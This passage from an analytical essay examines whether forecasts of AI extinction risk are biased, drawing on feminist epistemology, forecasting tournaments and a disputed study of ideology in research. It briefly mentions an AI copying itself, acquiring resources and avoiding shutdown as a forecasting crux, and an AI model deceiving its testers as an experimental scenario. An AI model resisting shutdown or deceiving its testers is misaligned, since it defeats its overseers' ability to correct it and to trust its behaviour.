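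The best evidence that demography matters is about what people choose to study. Rembrand Koning and his colleagues analysed American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to invent something for women's health. Mathias Nielsen and his colleagues examined more than 1.5 million medical papers and found that papers with women among the authors were more likely to analyse sex and gender.

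Neither study shows that women's results were more often correct, but the choice of research topics can affect the accuracy of later estimates. For example, if a more varied group of researchers studied how AI might strengthen a dictatorship, forecasters would have better evidence about permanent tyranny, though they would still need people to judge that evidence well.

### Testing the forecasters

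Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made short-range forecasts as well as forecasts for the century, so its organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute could later check some of the answers. In 2025 the organisers reported that the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Weighting the two groups equally would have given about 5.5%, a worse forecast than the experts' alone. Forecasts of AI systems' scores on three sets of test questions showed the same pattern. On these questions, the superforecasters' different opinion added to the experts' error instead of offsetting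 it, like the answer of 40 in the earlier example.

The problem persisted in 2026, when the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress.

A forecaster who thought extinction unlikely mainly because she expected slow progress should therefore raise her estimate, but one who expected people to keep control of even very capable systems has less reason to do so. The 2025 report found no relationship between how accurate people had been on the short-range questions and how large they thought the existential risk was, so an organiser can't use these results to decide whether to give more weight to the worried forecasters or the sceptical ones.

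The two sides might agree if they had longer to talk. In 2024 the institute published an *adversarial collaboration*, a study that people who disagree carry out together, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic at 0.12%. Both groups spent weeks reading, discussing and looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

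Neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning the answer would close about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between them.

The researchers found little sign that the disagreement came from misunderstanding or lack of effort. The two sides differed little about what would happen by 2030, but they disagreed about the longer term and about more general matters, such as how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs. Their estimates were much closer on a broader question. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

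This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, so it doesn't show what would happen in an ordinary panel. Still, it is some evidence against expecting good discussion to produce agreement. The participants met several of Longino's conditions unusually well, since they heard serious criticism from people with different assumptions and responded to it in detail. They came away with a clearer account of their disagreement. A government can use that account to see that the forecasters disagree about long-run prospects, which it couldn't tell if an organiser published only the average.

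### Citizens' assemblies and public panels

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members of the public by lot, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. Ireland convened one with 99 citizens in 2016 to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. The citizens recommended changing the constitution, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved a change. The main question was what the law ought to allow, and doctors and lawyers have no special authority on that question.

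AI raises similar questions. People have to decide how much of AI's benefits to give up for safety, whether a comfortable future without further technological progress would be a catastrophe, and how much power a government should have to stop a dangerous project. Cremer and Kemp wanted to submit the field's policy recommendations to such assemblies. An assembly is a good remedy if a narrow group has been answering these questions for everyone else, as long as its organisers don't settle the answers in advance through their choice of options.

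Some political theorists, such as Hélène Landemore, expect more from public participation. She argues that including everyone in decisions on equal terms tends to produce better predictions as well as better solutions, because it brings in more ways of thinking. She relies heavily on Hong and Page. Her proposals include replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

Romaniega replies that Hong and Page's theorem assumes everyone ranks the possible answers in the same way, whereas citizens disagree about what a good society is and even about justice. Berger, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversität und Demokratie*, add that the "best performers" in the original model are not really experts, so their defeat doesn't show that the public would beat experts. These objections considerably weaken the idea that an assembly would forecast well. They don't affect the case for using assemblies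 to settle values, which rests on people's right to a say in decisions that affect them.

Most members of a public panel asked for the probability of extinction from AI would know little about the subject beforehand and would learn about it from speakers the organisers invited. A hundred citizens who have heard the same two speakers will share those speakers' mistakes, however varied their own backgrounds. If the speakers disagreed, many members would probably choose a figure somewhere between theirs, so their estimates would reflect the choice of speakers more than the actual risk.

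Citizens could still improve forecasts by questioning the forecasters' assumptions about institutions. An organiser could record each forecaster's estimate before and after this questioning. The people who knew most about the subject would remain responsible for the estimates.

A government could also combine an assembly's judgement about values with a separate forecast. Suppose the assembly decides that missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. By the earlier formula, an effective precaution would be worth taking if the risk is above 1%. The AI experts' median in the tournament was above 1% and the superforecasters' was below it, so the government would still have to decide which forecast to trust. But if the assembly thought a miss would be 999 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.1%, and either forecast would justify the precaution.

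## Can the claim of bias be tested?

A government choosing between forecasts of 3% and 0.38% would want to know whether either group of forecasters is biased. Feminist philosophers of science give general reasons to suspect any like-minded group of bias. Their critics reply that no one has produced evidence of it, and some of the critics' objections suggest that such evidence is impossible to get.

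### The critics' case

Cassandra Pinnick (1994), in *Feminist Epistemology*, challenged Sandra Harding's arguments, which she considered the best available. She concluded that no feminist epistemology of science deserves the name, because it runs into the familiar problems of relativism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on the group that holds it. She also complained that evidence was missing. If research that begins from marginalised lives gives better results, somebody should be able to show this by comparing it with other research.

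Susan Haack, a philosopher who calls herself an "old feminist", wrote in *Knowledge and Propaganda* (1993) that the phrase "feminist epistemology" was as odd as "Republican epistemology". Some feminists had claimed that women can have insights into the theory of knowledge that men can't easily get. Haack could not see how the evidence supported this. In her experience, the old questions about knowledge are very hard for either sex.

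Haack (1998) later conceded that women who learn at an impressionable age that there are women's ways of philosophising do come to think somewhat alike, but she said this is no evidence that women in general think alike. A researcher who recruited only women trained in feminist theory might therefore measure the effect of the training.

Haack's larger worry was about politics replacing inquiry. Haack (1995) borrowed the term "sham reasoning" from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who used it for arguing for a conclusion one has already settled on. A critic who decides in advance that forecasters must be biased, and then looks for the bias, is doing this. So is a forecaster who decides in advance that AI will be deadly, or an engineer who decides in advance that it won't.

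Haack nevertheless agrees with Longino that if scientists have different preconceptions, one person's prejudice can check another's. She denies that this requires proportional representation of women or black people, which would make sense only if all women, or all black people, thought alike. She also denies that every idea deserves an equal hearing, since science needs some way to keep out cranks. So Haack and Longino disagree mainly about which differences help, and that question looks open to investigation.

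In 2003 Pinnick, Noretta Koertge and Robert Almeder published *Scrutinizing Feminist Epistemology*, a collection of critical essays that included a reprint of Haack's essay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most important charge in the collection, as in Haack's work, is that feminist epistemologists confuse facts with values and put political limits on the conclusions they will accept, which would lead them to suppress inconvenient truths and promote convenient falsehoods.

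Another contributor, Meera Nanda, warned that praising "feminine" ways of thinking could trap women in traditional roles. An organiser who invited women onto a forecasting panel because women are supposedly more cautious or caring would be relying on this kind of stereotype.

### How a claim can avoid refutation

Liam Kofi Bright worries that the achievement thesis lets theorists discount members of a group who disagree with them. This becomes a practical problem when somebody tries to test standpoint theory. Suppose a theorist predicts that people who have suffered from automated decisions will trust AI companies less than forecasters do. An interviewer then finds one of these people, a benefits claimant, who trusts the companies completely. The theorist can say that this claimant has not yet achieved the standpoint, and can say the same about anyone else who doesn't fit the prediction.

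Milanovich has an answer to the charge of dogmatism, but it is not definite enough for a test. A test requires deciding who has the standpoint before anyone learns what those people believe about the question.

Another objection, which Pinnick and Haack do not make, arises from the debate about AI. A critic can allege bias whichever way the estimates turn out to be wrong, using explanations that are each plausible but together fit any result. If members of the AI existential-risk community overestimate a danger, she can blame their taste for dramatic scenarios, or the organisations that would lose their purpose if the danger were small. If they underestimate it, she can blame their love of technology or their friendships with people at AI companies.

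An unbiased group will also make errors, and we can suppose that these are equally likely to be too high or too low. If the critic's theory is so flexible that it also gives each direction a 50% chance, finding out which way the group erred doesn't help us decide whether it was biased.

A critic who makes a definite prediction can gain support for her theory, but she can also lose more if she is wrong. Suppose she says there is a 90% chance that the error is on the high side. If it is, the result favours her theory by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If the error is on the low side, the result counts against her theory by 0.5/0.1, or 5 to 1.

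Defenders of the field can be just as flexible. They can treat an outsider who agrees with them as independent confirmation, and one who disagrees as someone who hasn't read enough about AI safety.

The last objection, a common one in philosophy, is that where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Rejecting a belief only because of its origin is called the *genetic fallacy*. If you learn that a thermometer has been stuck at 20 degrees for a week, you have no reason to think the room is hotter or colder than that, but you have a good reason to look for another thermometer.

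Similarly, if someone proved that a group of forecasters would have said 10% whatever the evidence, a government should ignore their figure and go back to what it would have believed without it, rather than cut the figure to 1%. Evidence about an estimate's origin can therefore reduce our confidence in it, but we need other evidence to reach a better estimate. By Okruhlik's argument, knowing the origin may also help us decide where to look for a neglected rival.

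### The hoax paper about superintelligence

Critics of feminist scholarship have also tried ridicule. Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose wrote a series of bogus papers and sent them to academic journals to show that the journals would publish nonsense if it had the right politics. One of the papers, *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, applied feminist epistemology to AI safety. They wrote it under the name of Stephanie Moore, a fictitious scholar.

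The hoaxers summarize their paper as arguing that AI is dangerous because people are programming it with masculine, imperialist and rationalist data. It claims that white men know this and fear that machines will subordinate them as they have subordinated others. Its proposed solution is to give AI "irrationalist" knowledge and put it in charge of humanity.

The journal *Feminist Theory* had not accepted the paper. The hoaxers list it as awaiting a decision after a first round of review. They say the reviewers asked them only to shorten it and follow the journal's style. If their account is complete, it is embarrassing for the reviewers. But it is the hoaxers' own account of an unfinished process at one journal. Without a similar hoax on journals in other fields, we can't tell whether these reviewers were unusually easy to fool.

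The paper is also a parody of psychoanalytic and postmodern theory. It does not test Longino's view that criticism exposes hidden assumptions, and refuting the paper would not help establish whether risk estimates are accurate.

### What the defenders say

Defenders answer the charge of political censorship by pointing to the rules they have proposed. Longino wants scientists to answer criticism from every point of view, including criticism of theories that feminists like. A community that suppressed an inconvenient result would break her rules. This is a good reply to the claim that feminist epistemology *requires* censorship, though critics may still doubt that its supporters always follow the rules.

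Defenders also say that the critics are attacking an outdated view. For a brief period in the early 1980s, a few theorists argued that women have a distinctive way of thinking, but other feminists disputed this at the time. Wylie's later version makes only contingent claims, which investigators can check.

In her 1995 paper "Objectivity and the Double Standard for Feminist Epistemologies", the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd accused critics of feminist epistemology of a double standard. Philosophers with no connection to feminism had been discussing the limits of objectivity for decades, and their colleagues treated this as ordinary philosophy. When feminists raised similar questions, people demanded that they prove they were not enemies of science.

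Lloyd's complaint is a fair comment on how the critics argued, but it doesn't answer Pinnick's request for evidence. If other philosophers have also made claims without evidence, the remedy is to ask them for evidence too.

Several standpoint theorists have tried to meet the request by stating more precisely what advantage they claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three testable versions of the claim. Each suggests an experiment with AI forecasters, though none of the three theorists proposed one.

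Miriam Solomon suggests that achieving a feminist standpoint involves traits that psychologists associate with creative thinking. If so, people who have achieved such a standpoint should think of more possibilities. An experimenter could ask them and a comparison group to list ways an AI system might cause a disaster, or ways people might prevent one. Judges who did not know who had written each list would then count the distinct and plausible ideas.

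Laura Ruetsche suggests that the advantage may be a trained ability to recognise certain evidence, as an experienced observer of primates notices social interactions that a beginner misses. An experimenter could test this by giving people the first half of the file on a real safety complaint and asking them whether the organisation fixed the problem. If years of fighting institutions had taught some of them to recognise such evidence, those people should guess right more often than the others.

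People who hold power can hide how they use it, partly because those beneath them are afraid to talk. Kristina Rolin thinks a feminist standpoint helps inquirers overcome this. To test this, two teams, one of them trained in her approach, could investigate how an AI company treats staff who raise concerns. If a court or regulator later released the company's records, they would show which team had found out more.

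Defenders do cite one success, the study of why science has a shortage of women. Rolin and Wylie argue that scientists who studied this from a feminist standpoint produced theories that fit the evidence better than other researchers' did. Pinnick asked for this kind of comparison, but the philosophers who made it were sympathetic to the approach. The subject was also discrimination against women, where standpoint theorists would most expect an advantage, so the example offers little support for a claim about extinction.

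Some feminists would rather drop the general theory. In *The Epistemological Ties that Bind*, Clough argues against feminist theories of truth and knowledge, and thinks that feminists accomplish more by criticising particular pieces of science. On her view, someone who suspects that AI forecasters are biased should pick a forecast and find out what is wrong with it.

### The forecasts have the same weakness

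Finding out what is wrong with a forecast of extinction is difficult. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and another gives 5%. If people are still here in 2100, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 0.995 and the second 0.95. The outcome favours the lower forecast by a factor of only

0.995 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05.

Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would be about 51% confident in the lower one if humanity survived the next three-quarters of a century. To favour it by 20 to 1, she would need to see about 65 independent worlds like ours all survive that long. Extinction would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

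Larger disagreements don't help much. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the other side put it at 20%, but survival until 2100 would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1.

Lloyd's complaint about double standards is more useful here than it was against Pinnick. Anyone who dismisses the charge of bias because nobody can check it against an extinction has to dismiss the estimates of extinction risk for the same reason, including the very low ones. If she thinks the estimates deserve attention because the reasoning behind them is good, critics may examine that reasoning too and look for bias in the parts researchers can check.

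### Seventy-one teams and one question

Social scientists have tried to measure this sort of bias directly. One old method is to change only a study's conclusion and see whether reviewers change their opinion of its quality. Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two versions of a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript better when the activists had higher well-being.

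*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) looks for bias in the research itself. It uses data from an earlier project by Breznau and two colleagues, in which 158 researchers in 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Every team received the same survey data. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then analysed the data however it thought best.

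The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The average was slightly positive for the 31 teams that favoured immigration (0.014) and slightly negative for the 9 that opposed it (−0.019), with the moderates in between. These differences are small, as Borjas and Breznau acknowledge. The teams differed more in their extreme results. Of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams.

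The average gap grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for each team's size, academic disciplines, statistical skill and experience of the topic. If the teams' views made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It is as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the adjusted estimates.

Borjas and Breznau traced 68% of the gap to combinations of five decisions. Teams had to decide whether to combine people's answers about jobs, health and other programmes into a single score, whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year, which countries and survey years to include, and whether to use a model that allows for differences between countries and years. A researcher could defend any of these choices. If Borjas and Breznau are right, these choices show how Longino's background assumptions work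 in practice.

The earlier project concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau think it reached this conclusion because it adjusted for the teams' design choices. If ideology affects results through those choices, adjusting for them hides that effect, just as a study of smoking would find little harm if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

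The participants also graded one another's research designs without knowing who had written them or what results they gave. Moderate teams got the best average score, 0.35 on a standardised scale, against 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. This might mean that strong views lead to worse research. But Borjas and Breznau point out that reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, and an unconventional one could be closer to the truth.

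They acknowledge other limits. The original project was not designed to test for ideological bias, only nine teams opposed immigration, and some researchers may have hidden unpopular opinions. Most importantly, the researchers' ideology was not randomly assigned, so something else about the teams could have caused the difference.

### The dispute over four teams

The study attracted attention from people who already wanted more political diversity in universities. *Scientists Are People* (Selterman, 2026), a post on the blog of Heterodox Academy, which promotes viewpoint diversity, presented the study as evidence that scholars' politics can affect their conclusions. Two sociologists then reanalysed the data.

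Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that they depended on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's coding of the variables had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored those estimates, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they defined the outcome and weighted the estimates as the earlier project had done.

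The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains how a team can remain in the data without influencing the estimated effect. Borjas and Breznau compared teams with similar disciplinary backgrounds, so a team that is the only one in its category has nothing to be compared with. The post also reports that Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of the 84 analyses they ran. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred analysis and two close variants of it.

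In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the critique required them to correct their conclusions. Of the 883 alternative analyses they ran, 88.2% showed an effect of ideology, though by a looser standard of significance than usual.

Two pairs of competent researchers analysed the same data in dozens or hundreds of ways, and one pair nearly always found the effect while the other almost never did. The critics' case seems stronger, because the unadjusted gap is small and the result depends heavily on how one classifies a few teams' disciplines. But the data are also too limited to show that ideology had no effect. The safest conclusion is that the study is a good example of how to look for bias, but it provides poor evidence of how much bias there is.

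A reader of the blog post pointed out that it isn't clear which result a supporter of immigration would want, and no reanalysis could fix that problem. Many left-wing academics would be glad to learn that immigration increases support for social programmes, but the reader's libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might reduce that support. Anyone who says that a techno-utopian would want a high estimate of AI risk, or a low one, faces the same difficulty.

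The immigration study also had no correct answer to compare the teams' results with. Even if the effect were solid, it would show that researchers lean towards their own views, but not which of them were wrong.

### A test for AI forecasters

A better test of bias in AI forecasting would start with a prediction of which way the forecasts will err. For example, a critic who thinks the AI existential-risk community wrongly assumes nobody can stop AI could predict that its members will underestimate how often companies and governments hold AI back. She could also predict that panels which include certain outsiders will underestimate it less. She would have to say which outsiders, since different groups would push the estimates in different directions. She would then register her predictions publicly, with a date, before anyone made a forecast.

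The organisers would write questions that will have answers within a year or two, such as whether a particular company will postpone a release after a model fails a safety test, or whether a particular regulator will issue a binding order by a certain date. In every question, "yes" would mean restraint, so a low forecast would always mean pessimism about people's ability to stop AI.

Although an experimenter cannot randomise people's gender or life history, she can randomly assign them to panels, some made up only of community members and others mixing members with newcomers. This would remove one weakness of the immigration study, because chance would decide which members worked with newcomers. Every panel would receive the same evidence, and panellists would write down their own forecasts before discussing them, so that the organisers could see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

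The organisers should also separate demographic differences from intellectual ones. Peters complains in *Implicit Bias, Ideological Bias, and Epistemic Risks in Philosophy* that philosophers who study bias in their own field have concentrated on gender and race and overlooked politics. One set of panels could therefore add women who share the community's assumptions, a second could add men who reject them, and a third could add women who reject them. If forecasts improved only when the newcomers rejected the assumptions, Haack would be right about which kind of diversity helps.

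People may not be candid about their assumptions, especially if they expect an unpopular answer to become public. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) measured economists' politics from their writing instead. They trained a program to predict political behaviour from the text of articles, using economists whose campaign contributions or petition signatures were on record. A similar program might sort forecasters by what they have written about AI, although it would misclassify some of them.

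The organisers could also test for a standpoint by asking standpoint theorists to select participants who have one, using interviews that do not mention AI forecasts. The theorists would have to submit their list before the forecasting began, so that they could not remove someone because of that person's forecast.

To measure bias, the organisers would average *p* − *y* over all the questions, where *p* is the forecast for a question and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A negative average would mean the panel had underestimated how often people restrain AI.

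The table gives some possible results, with invented figures.

| Average forecast, community only | Average forecast, mixed panels | Events that happened | What follows for the critic's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 45% | 50% | Supported |
| 35% | 35% | 50% | The community was biased, but mixing did not help |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No sign of the predicted bias |
| 35% | 45% | 20% | Contradicted; the community was closer |

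Luck could produce a small error. If 100 unrelated events each have a 50% chance, the share that happens will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points, because √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. An error of 15 points would be hard to explain as luck. The organisers would need at least 400 questions to detect a 5-point bias reliably. They would need even more if many of the questions concerned the same company, since one decision by its managers could settle several of them.

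The critic should agree in advance on what would make her withdraw the claim. She might, for example, agree to withdraw it if the community-only panels' estimates are less than 5 points too low across 400 questions. She and a defender of the community should also agree on how to classify the participants and which adjustments to make, then hand the analysis to someone else. Auspurg and Brüderl would have had much less to dispute if Borjas and Breznau had been able to do this before the 71 teams began.

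Standpoint theorists expect marginalised people to know things that others don't, and giving everyone the same file prevents them from contributing much of that knowledge. The organisers could let half of the panels add their own evidence. If mixed panels did better only when they could add evidence, the newcomers would have helped through what they knew, and members of the community could learn it from them without changing who sits on the panel.

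An experiment using the method of Abramowitz and colleagues would be quicker, because the experimenters wouldn't have to wait for any event to happen. Researchers would receive a report on whether an AI model deceives its testers, in two versions that are identical except that one finds deception and the other finds none. If members of the community rated the methods more highly when the result was alarming, and other AI researchers did the reverse, both groups would be letting the conclusion affect their judgement of the evidence. Neither would necessarily be unreasonable, because a result that contradicts what we have good reason to believe is more likely to be a mistake.

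Even a clear result would have a limited effect on estimates of extinction risk. Suppose the test showed that the community underestimates by 10 percentage points how often people hold AI back. In the four-step model, a forecaster who had given a 50% chance that people fail to stop a dangerous system might reduce it to 40%, and her estimate of the risk would drop from about 6% to 5%. To make this change, she would have to assume that people facing a system more capable than themselves would behave roughly as they do when a product fails a test. A critic who thinks the true risk is a tenth of the community's figure would need to find larger errors, probably in the community's assumptions about how AI systems acquire goals, and write questions that could expose them.
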